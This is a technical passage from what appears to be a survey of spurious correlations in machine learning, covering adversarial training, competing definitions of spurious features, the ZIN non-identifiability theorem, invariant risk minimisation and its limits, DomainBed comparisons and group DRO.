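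Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained image networks on five benchmarks. These networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained networks did, especially when trained with p = 2. A penalty defined without reference to specific features can therefore increase a model's reliance on a spurious feature.

### Choosing what the adversary may change

Adversarial training also requires someone to choose Δ, the set of allowed changes. Δ should contain only changes that leave the correct label the same, and which changes do so depends on the task. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned an MNIST 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. If Δ includes this change, training teaches the model to label the 5 as a 3.

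They also tested a model that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of the test digits correctly even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within this limit to try to make people read them as different digits. This worked for 37% of the digits that a program altered and 88% of those that the researchers altered by hand. The model agreed with people on 60% of the first set and 12% of the second, because it often kept the original label, as guaranteed, when people saw a different digit.

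A smaller limit does not always solve the problem. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) compares two changes to a photograph of a tennis ball. Measured with p = 2, the first is nearly imperceptible and has a size of 24.3, while the second replaces the ball with a strawberry and has a size of 23.2. Any limit that allows the first change therefore also allows the second.

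Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding the right distance measure is as hard as the classification task itself. Suppose that, under some measure, inputs with the same label are always closer to each other than to inputs with a different label. With one labelled example per class, we could then classify any new input perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Practical adversarial training uses a rough substitute for such a measure, so Ilyas and colleagues describe robustness as relative to a notion of similarity that people select.

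### Noise, fog and birdsong

A rough substitute can still help if new data differ from the training data in ways that resemble the allowed changes. Yin and colleagues examined this with CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs. In earlier experiments, adversarial training had improved accuracy on noisy images and many blurred ones but reduced it on images with fog or altered contrast. On the strongest contrast change, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%.

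They attributed the difference to the *spatial frequency* of the damage, or how quickly it varies across the image. Noise varies from pixel to pixel, while fog changes large areas together. When they added noise of one frequency at a time, the adversarially trained network resisted high frequencies much better than an ordinary network did, and the lowest frequencies somewhat worse. Adversarial training seems to have made the network ignore fine detail and depend more on broad patterns, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

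However, frequency does not explain everything. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, which applies varied changes to images, improved accuracy on nearly all kinds of damage. This suggests variety matters more than any single well-chosen disturbance.

In more recent work, adversarial training showed a clear benefit for sound. Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, trained networks on recordings of individual birds and tested them on recordings of soundscapes, where several species often call at once. Adversarial training improved the average score by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training, so a score of 0.30 would become about 0.33. This may be because microphones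 and background noise alter recordings in small, scattered ways, much as adversarial perturbations do. But the method also perturbs the network's weights during training, and the comparison does not show how much each kind of perturbation contributed.

### Five definitions and two test cases

Other definitions are based on how a feature relates to the label. Two examples show how much these definitions differ: the grass behind a cow when the task is to tell cows from camels, and the word "not" when the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. "The dog is not asleep" contradicts "The dog is asleep" but follows from "The dog is awake".

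| A feature is spurious if... | Grass | "Not" | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| it does not cause the label | Spurious | Depends on whether the sentence or the label came first | Causes and effects |
| its relation to the label varies between environments | Spurious if grass goes with cows more reliably in some environments | Spurious if "not" goes with contradiction more reliably in some environments | The environment of each example |
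| it is a single word that predicts the label | Spurious, if we treat "grass" as a word | Spurious | Labelled examples and a list of features |
| it adds information that the label does not require in ideal data | Spurious | Spurious | All the factors that could mislead a model |
| adding it would not reliably produce the label | Spurious | Spurious but often necessary | The correct label after a change |

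In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) still uses this definition for machine learning, and notes that researchers often attribute models' reliance on spurious features to the simplicity of those features. The usual test is to intervene on the feature, holding everything else fixed, and see whether the label changes. For example, a cow moved from grass to sand is still a cow, so grass is a spurious feature for the label "cow".

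Whether "not" is spurious depends on how the data was created. If an annotator reads two existing sentences and chooses a label, the word helps cause the label. But crowd workers often negated the first sentence when asked to write a contradiction. In that case the label came first and caused the word, so "not" is spurious even if the sentence pair is the same in both cases.

Two variables can be dependably correlated even if neither causes the other. Bell and Wang point out that the moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not change the brightness, but someone could still predict one from the other fairly well. A penalty on all non-causal features would remove this useful information.

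One definition classifies features by whether their relationship to the label varies between environments. A feature f is invariant if P(y | f(x)) is the same in every environment, and spurious otherwise. In Arjovsky and colleagues' coloured digits, colour was a more reliable guide to the label in one training environment than in the other, while shape was equally reliable in both, so colour is spurious and shape is invariant. This definition needs no theory of causes, but it does need environments in which the misleading feature's relationship to the label differs. If grass were an equally reliable sign of a cow rather than a camel in every environment, it would count as invariant.

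Schwartz and Stanovsky call such correlations "ungeneralizable". Few relationships in real data are exactly constant, so, as they note, someone still has to decide how much variation is too much.

**Every single word.** They also discuss a stricter proposal by Gardner and colleagues from 2021. Under this proposal, any correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because context can always change what the word implies. A dataset passes only if

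P(y | word) = 1 / (number of labels)

for every word and label. Anyone can check this by counting, so it is the only one of the five definitions that needs nothing beyond labelled examples and a choice of features. But it makes nearly everything spurious. In film reviews, "amazing" fails the test just as "not" does, and if we treated parts of a picture as words, a camel's hump would fail along with the grass.

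Schwartz and Stanovsky show that balancing individual words across labels is not enough to prevent a model from learning spurious features. In their example, the training phrases "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative, so each word appears equally often with both labels. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and it may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would leave nothing to learn, because each phrase would have to appear equally often with both labels.

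**Not needed in ideal data.** Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, imagine a dataset in which every label occurs equally often with every misleading factor, so that cows and camels appear on every background. Let T(x) be the smallest summary of the input that keeps all its information about the label in this ideal dataset. A learned representation T′(x) contains spurious features if

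H_ideal( T′(x) | T(x) ) > 0.

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The condition means that knowing T(x) leaves some uncertainty about T′(x), so T′(x) carries extra information. We can know that the animal is a cow without knowing whether it is standing on grass, so a representation that records the grass contains a spurious feature. Zhou and colleagues also classify negation as spurious, because "Don't worry" and "Be calm" mean the same thing but only one contains a negation.

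Zhou and colleagues' formula is stricter than these examples suggest. If a picture always makes the correct label clear, the smallest sufficient summary is the label itself. Horns would then be spurious too, because some cows have them and others don't, even though horns help distinguish a cow from a camel. In the negation example, their summary is the sentence's meaning, which contains much more than the label.

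They acknowledge that the ideal distribution is not available in practice. Constructing it would require a list of every misleading factor, and that list is much of what we wanted from the definition. They prove that the smallest summary would be the same for the training data and the ideal data if both covered the same inputs and had the same relation between input and label. Real datasets fall short of this because they may lack some of those inputs, such as cows in deserts.

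**Necessary and sufficient.** Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use two probabilities. For a feature and a label y,

PN = P( the label would stop being y without the feature | the feature is present and the label is y ),

PS = P( the label would become y with the feature | the feature is absent and the label is not y ).

PN is the *probability of necessity* and PS is the *probability of sufficiency*. Spuriousness is defined as 1 − PS, averaged over contexts. Removing the grass does not stop a cow from being a cow, so PN is 0. Adding grass does not turn a camel into a cow, so PS is also 0 and the grass has a spuriousness of 1.

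Removing "not" from "The dog is not asleep" makes the sentence repeat "The dog is asleep" instead of contradicting it, so the probability of necessity (PN) is high. But adding "not" to a sentence about a hungry cat would not make it contradict "The dog is asleep", so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is low. This definition therefore classes "not" as spurious, even though a model needs it to do the task. Joshi and colleagues admit that the definition may be too strict for language, because context can alter the effect of almost any feature, and they suggest treating spuriousness as a matter of degree.

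The difference between grass and "not" matters for training methods that remove features. Joshi and colleagues tested this on MNLI, another dataset about how two sentences relate, by removing two features from a language model. The first was "!!", an irrelevant string they had added to some sentences. The second was word overlap between the two sentences, which has a high PN because replacing a shared word usually changes the answer. To remove a feature, they repeatedly deleted the parts of the model's internal representation from which a simple classifier could detect it. Removing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on pairs of sentences that shared most of their words but did not follow from each other.

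Balancing the training data also made "!!" much harder to detect in the model's representation, lowering its score for ease of detection from 47.6 to 10.2. The score for word overlap hardly changed, going from 3.5 to 3.6. Joshi and colleagues explain that the model still needs word overlap in combination with other features, just as it needs "not" to interpret "not good".

### When informativeness and invariance disagree

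*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) compares two of these ideas. A word is *informative* if it predicts the label by itself, which is what Gardner and colleagues object to. The label is *invariant* to a word if replacing the word would leave the label unchanged. Eisenstein constructed artificial restaurant reviews in which the informative words are not the same as the words that affect the label.

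Each review has the form "the pizza was delicious", with a dish, a verb and an adjective. Suppose that 40% of reviews praise pizza, 40% criticise sushi, 10% criticise pizza and 10% praise sushi. "Pizza" is then informative, because 80% of pizza reviews are positive. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a review would not change its sentiment, so the label is invariant to the dish.

The opposite can happen with the other two words. Suppose that four endings are equally common:

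- "was delicious" (positive);
- "wasn't disappointing" (positive);
- "was disappointing" (negative);
- "wasn't delicious" (negative).

Each of the four words appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so none correlates with the label on its own. But the label depends on both the verb and the adjective, since swapping "was" for "wasn't", or "delicious" for "disappointing", always reverses the sentiment.

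If positive reviewers used "wasn't" slightly less often, this balance would break, and "was", "delicious" or both would become informative without any bias in the ordinary sense. Eisenstein therefore expects almost every word in real text to be informative, which makes informativeness a poor guide to what a penalty should remove. He recommends focusing on features that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, such as the dish. Reviewers elsewhere may well prefer sushi, which would change how the dish correlates with the label, but they are unlikely to use "delicious" as a criticism.

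Counting how often words and labels occur together is not enough to find these features. Those counts determine informativeness, but invariance depends on what would happen to the label if someone changed the text. Eisenstein concludes that no meaningful definition of spuriousness is possible without domain knowledge. The two criteria also treat "wasn't" and the adjective alike, although some researchers would like a model to associate sentiment with the adjective instead.

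### Definitions that data cannot evaluate

A definition can be useful even if nobody can compute it from the data. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that measuring PN and PS takes a lot of work, because at the very least a person has to check the altered examples. But their definition specifies which examples to check. For instance, a language model can replace "not" with other words that fit, and people can then label the new sentences. Many features don't need an experiment at all, such as a director's name, which we already know does not make a film review positive.

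The definitions also help researchers choose a test. For an irrelevant feature such as grass, researchers can change the background and check that the model's answer stays the same. This test would be wrong for "not", because a good model should often change its answer when the word is removed. Researchers can instead collect pairs of sentences that both contain "not" but have different labels, and check whether the model tells them apart.

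The results of such a test depend on how researchers vary the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large, a language model, on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the second sentence does not follow from the first. It was 93.6% accurate on such pairs from MNLI but only 56.2% accurate on pairs from HANS, a dataset designed to expose reliance on word overlap. HANS includes constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passive sentences, so some of the model's errors may come from unfamiliar grammar. According to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), MNLI fails three tests of whether a dataset is suitable for measuring spurious correlations, which is unsurprising because it was created for a different purpose.

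These definitions are useful to researchers, but they cannot serve as training penalties on their own. Software must calculate a penalty at every training step, and it cannot calculate what the label would have been if the cow had stood on sand. Someone has to supply that information first, for example by marking the grass in the images or adding pictures of cows in deserts.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, defines a correlation as spurious when it is between the label and a feature outside F_relevant, a set of features that a person has decided are relevant. Its example is photographs of land birds and water birds. The background is spurious if the task is to classify the birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, the background is relevant and the body is spurious. When every water bird in a collection is on water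 and every land bird is on land, both tasks give the same labels, so nobody can tell from the labelled photographs which task was intended.

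## Why labelled examples alone cannot identify the spurious feature

In the bird example, body and background always agreed, so nobody could tell from the labels which one mattered. Most datasets contain exceptions, such as water birds on land, but these are not enough to identify the spurious feature either. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) showed this in *ZIN* by describing two ways of producing a dataset that give exactly the same labelled examples but make different features spurious.

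### Two stories, one dataset

Suppose each example is a handwritten digit with a label Y and two features, its shape X₁ and its colour X₂. Y, X₁ and X₂ are each either 0 or 1. Half the examples come from each of two environments, but nobody recorded which environment each example came from.

In what we can call the *shape story*, the shape determines the label and the colour follows it:

1. The shape is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
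2. The label matches the shape with probability 0.75.
3. The colour matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, or 0.85 on average.

In the *colour story*, the roles are reversed:

1. The colour is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. The label matches the colour with probability 0.85.
3. The shape matches the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, or 0.75 on average.

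The shape story makes shape the invariant feature, because its relation to the label is the same in both environments, and makes colour spurious. The colour story does the opposite. In both stories, the last step depends only on the label and the environment, so we can multiply the average probabilities to get the pooled data:

| Features that match the label | Shape story | Colour story | Share of examples |
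|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.75 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.75 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.85 × 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.15 × 0.25 | 0.0375 |

Each row divides evenly between the labels 0 and 1, so every combination of shape, colour and label has the same probability under both stories. Any set of pooled examples is therefore equally probable under both, and collecting a million more would not help distinguish them.

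Choosing the wrong story is costly if the link between the label and the feature that follows it breaks. Suppose that this feature matches the label only 10% of the time in the test:

| The model relies on | Accuracy in training | Test accuracy if the shape story is true | Test accuracy if the colour story is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Colour | 85% | 10% | 85% |

A model trained with ERM would rely on colour, which is right in 0.2125/(0.2125 + 0.1125) ≈ 65% of the cases where the two features conflict. This works if colour is the intended feature and fails badly if shape is. Switching between the two doesn't help much either. A model that used shape 54% of the time and colour otherwise would be about 45% accurate in both tests, which is worse than tossing a coin.

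### Colored MNIST is the shape story

To build Colored MNIST, the red and green digits on which ERM failed, Arjovsky and colleagues first flipped a quarter of the labels and then based each digit's colour on the resulting label. Colour therefore contains information about the flips that shape does not, so it predicts the training labels better than shape does.

The shape explanation seems obviously right here because we know from outside the dataset that a 7 is a 7 in any colour. Someone could produce the same pooled images by choosing a colour, deriving the label from it, and then picking a random digit that matches the label. Lin and colleagues built such a dataset to test existing methods. Studying the images more closely would not reveal which procedure produced them, since the handwriting would be the same too.

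Turning the images grey worked on Colored MNIST, but it would hurt if colour were the core feature. It would remove that feature, and a network that relied on shape would score about 10%.

Sometimes the information needed to identify the spurious feature existed but was lost before training. Arjovsky and colleagues give MNIST as an example. Its source, the NIST collection, contained digits from different writers under different conditions. The makers of MNIST shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers, which made the sets more comparable but discarded the information about which patterns stay the same from one writer to the next.

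### Theorem 1

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the counterexample to a very broad class of datasets. They call the direct causes of the label the invariant features, X_v, since interventions elsewhere do not change how the label depends on its direct causes. The spurious features are X_s. The data arise from

Y = g(X_v, ε) and X = q(X_v, X_s),

where ε is random noise that is independent of X_v. The function q combines the features into the input X, such as an image, without losing any information about them. The training data are a mixture of environments,

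P(X, Y) = Σₑ αₑ Pₑ(X, Y),

where αₑ is the share of examples from environment e. The theorem states that there are then alternative invariant features X_v′ and spurious features X_s′ such that:

- X_v′ ≠ X_v, and X_v′ includes at least one of the features in X_s;
- X_v′ and X_s′, together with suitable noise, generate the same P(X, Y).

For every account of how the data arose, there is another that fits the data equally well but in which a spurious feature is a cause of the label. The theorem also requires P(X_s, Y) ≠ 0, presumably so that the conditional probabilities in the proof are defined.

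The proof relies on the fact that we can break a joint probability down in any order:

P(X_v) · P(Y | X_v) · P(X_s | Y, X_v) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s).

The left side follows the original account, in which X_v comes first. The right side starts with X_s. To turn the right side into a procedure that generates data, Lin and colleagues use the cumulative probability F(y | x_s) = P(Y ≤ y | X_s = x_s):

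1. Draw a value x_s of the spurious feature, and treat it as the cause.
2. Draw a random number η₁ between 0 and 1, and let the label be the smallest y for which F(y | x_s) ≥ η₁.
3. Draw another random number, η₂, and use it in the same way to generate X_v from its distribution given the label and x_s.

If red is the colour with the value 1, a red digit in the pooled examples has the label 0 with probability 0.15, so F(0) = 0.15 and F(1) = 1. The procedure gives the label 0 if η₁ is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise, so red digits get the label 1 in 85% of cases, as in the original data. If there are several invariant features, the proof exchanges only one of them for the spurious features and keeps the rest.

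This argument is general because it places no restrictions on how causes produce the label. It has a small gap, though, because the proof reproduces the pooled distribution but does not divide the alternative account into environments, as the counterexample does with its rates of 80% and 70%. With two binary features, such a division is usually easy to find, since many pairs of rates average 75%. But a feature that matches the label in every pooled example must also match it in every environment, so the alternative account cannot make their relationship vary within the training data.

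### Similar results in other fields

Similar proofs exist for other learning problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) covers methods that also have unlabelled test inputs. It proves that reweighting the training examples to resemble those inputs can greatly improve accuracy on one task and ruin it on another, even though the training data for the two tasks are indistinguishable. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can recover the separate factors behind unlabelled data, such as an object's shape and position, without inductive biases about both the models and the data, because a different set of factors, each mixing all the original ones, can generate the same data.

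Ben David and colleagues' results apply only to methods that use no labelled test examples. Even a few such examples would help a lot in the digit example. Among ten labelled test digits, we would expect the shape to match the label about seven or eight times if the shape story is true, but only once if the colour story is true.

The same problem occurs with graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two environments. The invariant part of each graph matches the label 80% of the time in both, while the spurious part matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other. When the data are pooled, both parts match the label 80% of the time, so the pooled examples can't be used to tell which part is spurious.

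### When the preference happens to be right

Theorem 1 implies that success on pooled data depends on something besides the data. A suitable inductive bias can be enough. On Colored MNIST, a small patch of a digit reveals its colour but rarely its full shape, so a penalty like PAR's would favour shape, the core feature. If colour were the core feature instead, the same penalty would suppress it. Lin and colleagues believe that the published successes of methods that don't use environment labels came from biases that suited the datasets.

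A little extra information may be enough to identify the spurious feature. Colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so we would only need to know whether the spurious feature is the stronger or the weaker predictor. Some methods for graphs assume one or the other, but Chen and colleagues point out that people usually don't know which is true. They propose a weaker assumption, *variation consistency*, which says that the spurious feature is either the stronger predictor in every environment or the weaker one in every environment.

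Chen and colleagues write that this assumption resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample. It excludes their own graph example, in which the spurious part is the stronger predictor in only one of the environments. However, colour is the stronger predictor in both environments of both the shape story and the colour story, so the assumption holds in each story and cannot be used to choose between them. Chen and colleagues' method also uses an assistant model that has to be sensitive to differences between environments, and the choice of that model may supply the missing information.

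### When someone has recorded the environments

Environment labels would settle the question directly, because the two stories differ within each environment:

| | Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape story | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| Colour story | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

The invariant feature is the one with the same rate in both environments. Invariant risk minimisation, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST, uses differences in rate between environments.

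Dividing the pooled data into two parts is not a substitute. If we divide it at random, each feature matches the label at the same rate in both parts, apart from chance differences. If we divide it using the features and labels, we can make either feature look spurious. Separating the examples in which colour matches the label from those in which it doesn't gives colour rates of 100% and 0%, while shape stays at 75% in both parts. Separating them by whether shape matches the label gives shape rates of 100% and 0%, while colour stays at 85%. We have no basis in the data for preferring either division.

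Genuine environments also have to differ enough. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied this in a linear model in which the label influences the spurious features, as it influences colour in Colored MNIST. If this influence is the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the invariant features. If it differs, and the differences affect all the spurious features, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

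k(d − k) / (m γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of invariant ones, m is the number of environments and γ measures how much the environments differ. Halving γ therefore quadruples the amount of data needed. In simulations with 20 features, four of them invariant, increasing γ from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the share of correctly chosen features from 20% to 100%. Choosing at random would also give 20%, so the smaller difference was useless in that test.

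Zhou and colleagues also constructed cases in which the data are sufficient to identify the invariant direction, but computing it may be impractical. Trying every possibility would take exponential time, and a fast algorithm would contradict their assumption that a related search problem has no fast solution. These are worst cases in an artificial setting, so they don't show that ordinary image datasets are this difficult.

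Even with informative environments, more than one set of features may be invariant. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the label has the same relation to its direct causes in every environment. But the same is true of any larger set that adds only features the label does not influence, so identifying the causes requires further assumptions. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) also has to rule out cases where spurious features exactly compensate for a missing invariant one.

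### When another variable gives a clue

If nobody recorded the environments, another variable may indirectly reveal them. For example, photographs often come with a time and place, and the link between an animal and its background may vary with both. Lin and colleagues use such a variable, Z, to divide the data into environments. Their method searches for the division ρ(Z) that makes the spurious features look as unstable as possible, while training the model to avoid unstable features.

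Their guarantee that this finds the invariant features depends on two conditions. The first must hold for every division ρ, and the second must hold for each spurious feature with at least one division:

H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v),

H(Y | X_s) − H(Y | X_s, ρ(Z)) ≥ C, for some C > 0.

Here H(Y | X_v) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know X_v. The first condition means that Z adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant features provide. The second means that Z changes how well each spurious feature predicts the label.

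Suppose each image in Colored MNIST has a date that reveals its environment. Shape leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label whether or not we know the date, so the first condition holds. Colour leaves 0.610 bits without the date and an average of 0.595 with it, so the second condition also holds, but the difference is small and takes a lot of data to detect reliably.

Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, their method identifies the invariant features if both conditions hold and can choose the wrong ones if either fails. The first condition fails if Z directly causes the label or results from it. It also fails if the division can depend freely on the input and label together, so the pooled data cannot serve as Z.

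The method was tested on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise smiling, which was correlated with gender in the training data, but the correlation differed in the test data. Z consisted of other annotations, such as whether the person was young or wore glasses. With one annotation, accuracy in the worst test case was 47.6%, the same as with ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimisation with environments based on gender reached 75.0%.

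However, one of the seven annotations was "high cheekbones". Smiling raises the cheeks, so this annotation may well be partly a result of the label, which would violate the first condition. The test results suggest that the method can tolerate some violation. But as Chen and colleagues point out, nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions, so choosing Z requires domain knowledge about how it relates to the label.

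## Penalties that use labelled environments or groups

Researchers can reduce a model's reliance on a spurious feature more directly if they have labels beyond the class. With environment labels, a method can search for features whose relation to the class stays the same across environments. Group labels, such as "water bird on land", require someone to decide beforehand which feature the model should not rely on, in this case the background.

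### One classifier for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues tested on Colored MNIST, divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from them. Let Rᵉ be the average loss in environment e. IRM minimises over Φ and w

Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ),

on the condition that, in every environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ would have a lower loss than w.

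The condition works because, with the usual losses, the best classifier outputs the probability of each label given the features. One classifier can be best in every environment only if these probabilities are the same in every environment, which is what it means for the features to be invariant. In the shape example, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. A classifier that uses only colour would therefore need a different confidence in each, while one that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both.

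Checking the condition exactly would mean finding the best classifier for each environment every time Φ changes. The practical version, IRMv1, uses a penalty instead:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole model, and w is a single number that multiplies its scores. The gradient measures how much the loss in environment e would change if the model became slightly more or less confident in all its answers. If the model is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another, both gradients differ from zero and the penalty grows.

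For the shape story, we can calculate both terms for three rules, each with the confidence that ERM would give it on the pooled data:

| The model uses | Loss, both environments added | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.125 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.845 | 0.0150 |
| Both | 0.709 | 0.0067 |

ERM selects the last rule. The shape rule has the lowest total of the three only if λ is above about 62. Even then, a rule that gives colour a very small weight has a slightly lower total, and this weight shrinks as λ grows.

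Arjovsky and colleagues also considered a more obvious penalty, the distance between w and the best classifier for each environment. In a small regression example, this penalty was discontinuous at the solution that ignores the spurious feature, and it approached zero as the representation Φ relied more on that feature. They fixed w at 1 because training could otherwise shrink Φ and enlarge w to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without changing any predictions.

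### Too few environments

Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that IRM's solution carries over to new environments covers only linear models with enough sufficiently different training environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many environments a classifier needs in a simple model of the data. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature is the label times a strength, plus random noise. The invariant features have the same strength in every environment, while the strengths of the d_e other features vary between environments. They assumed unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

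If the input is a linear mixture of the features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when E > d_e, apart from degenerate cases. When E ≤ d_e and the environments differ enough, some predictor that uses non-invariant features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects the wrong solution.

An example with two environments and two spurious features, colour and stroke thickness, shows why. Suppose the noise has the same variance throughout, and the features have these strengths:

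| | Colour | Thickness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Environment 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Each spurious feature's strength changes between the two environments, but the strength of their sum does not, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both. A third environment in which both features have strength 1 would expose the problem, because the strength of the sum would fall to 2. Each new environment rules out some of these combinations, but a photograph may have thousands of spurious features to combine. Colored MNIST has only one spurious feature, which may be why two environments are enough there.

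The number of environments needed also depends on how they differ. In Arjovsky and colleagues' simulations, which had three environments and ten spurious dimensions, IRM recovered the regression weights much more accurately than ERM did. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the simulations used regression rather than classification and their environments differed only in the amount of noise.

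### Non-linear features

Rosenfeld and colleagues also studied inputs that are an arbitrary non-linear function of the features, as pixels are. They constructed a predictor that behaves in two ways:

1. If the spurious features have values close to those in a training environment, it uses only the invariant features.
2. If they have any other values, it uses everything, as the ERM solution does.

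Almost all training examples fall under the first case, so the predictor looks invariant and its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. The share of training examples outside that case shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every example falls under the second case. If the links between the spurious features and the label are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor gets nearly every answer wrong.

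The proof shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Still, it means a low penalty is not evidence of invariance outside the training conditions, where IRM was supposed to help. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their results to several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

### Tuned ERM in DomainBed

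In practice, IRM and similar methods have also not reliably beaten ordinary training (ERM). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a shared test for methods that train on several domains and have to work on a new one, and described it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, including PACS and Colored MNIST. They held out one domain at a time, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

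They also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 settings. The figures are average accuracies in per cent on the held-out domains.

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best method, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
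| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average. ERM also beat previously published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it reached 85.7% compared with an earlier best of 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network (ResNet-50), careful tuning and strong data augmentation. The augmentation changed colours at random and converted some images to greyscale, so this version of ERM already discouraged the network from relying on colour in some ways.

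In the Colored MNIST columns, IRM beat ERM by nearly 12 points when the researchers chose settings using labelled test images, but the advantage disappeared when they used images from the training domains. Colour helps predict the labels of those images, so choosing settings by accuracy there favours the ones that suppress colour least. IRM therefore needs a way to choose λ that does not reward reliance on the spurious feature. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete.

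On the other six datasets, IRM averaged about 1.8 points lower than ERM, even with settings chosen on the test domain. However, these datasets don't closely match IRM's purpose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the domains differ mostly in how images look and probably not in how images relate to labels. If a spurious feature predicts the label equally well in photographs and cartoons, IRM has no varying relation to detect. The comparison is good reason to doubt that IRM works as a general remedy for new domains, but it is weaker evidence about cases where a spurious correlation is known to vary.

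### Training on the worst group

With group labels, training can work directly on the examples where the spurious feature misleads. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied *group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO), which replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over θ: max over g of E[ loss(θ; x, y) | group g ].

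The model needs the group labels only in training. To solve the problem, the program gives each group a weight q_g and repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from a random group g and compute its loss.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η · loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model on this example, with a step proportional to q_g.

Groups with high losses gain weight until the model improves on them.

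The choice of groups determines what the method suppresses. In the shape story, the two candidate rules have these accuracies:

| | First environment | Second environment | Groups where colour matches the label | Groups where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rule | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Shape rule | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If we use the environments as groups, the colour rule has the better worst-group accuracy, so group DRO keeps it. This agrees with Arjovsky and colleagues' proof that, under standard conditions, minimising the worst environment's loss gives a solution that minimising some weighted average of the losses could also give. The method therefore has no special tendency to find invariant features. If we instead define the groups by label and colour, worst-group accuracy is 75% for the shape rule and 0% for the colour rule.

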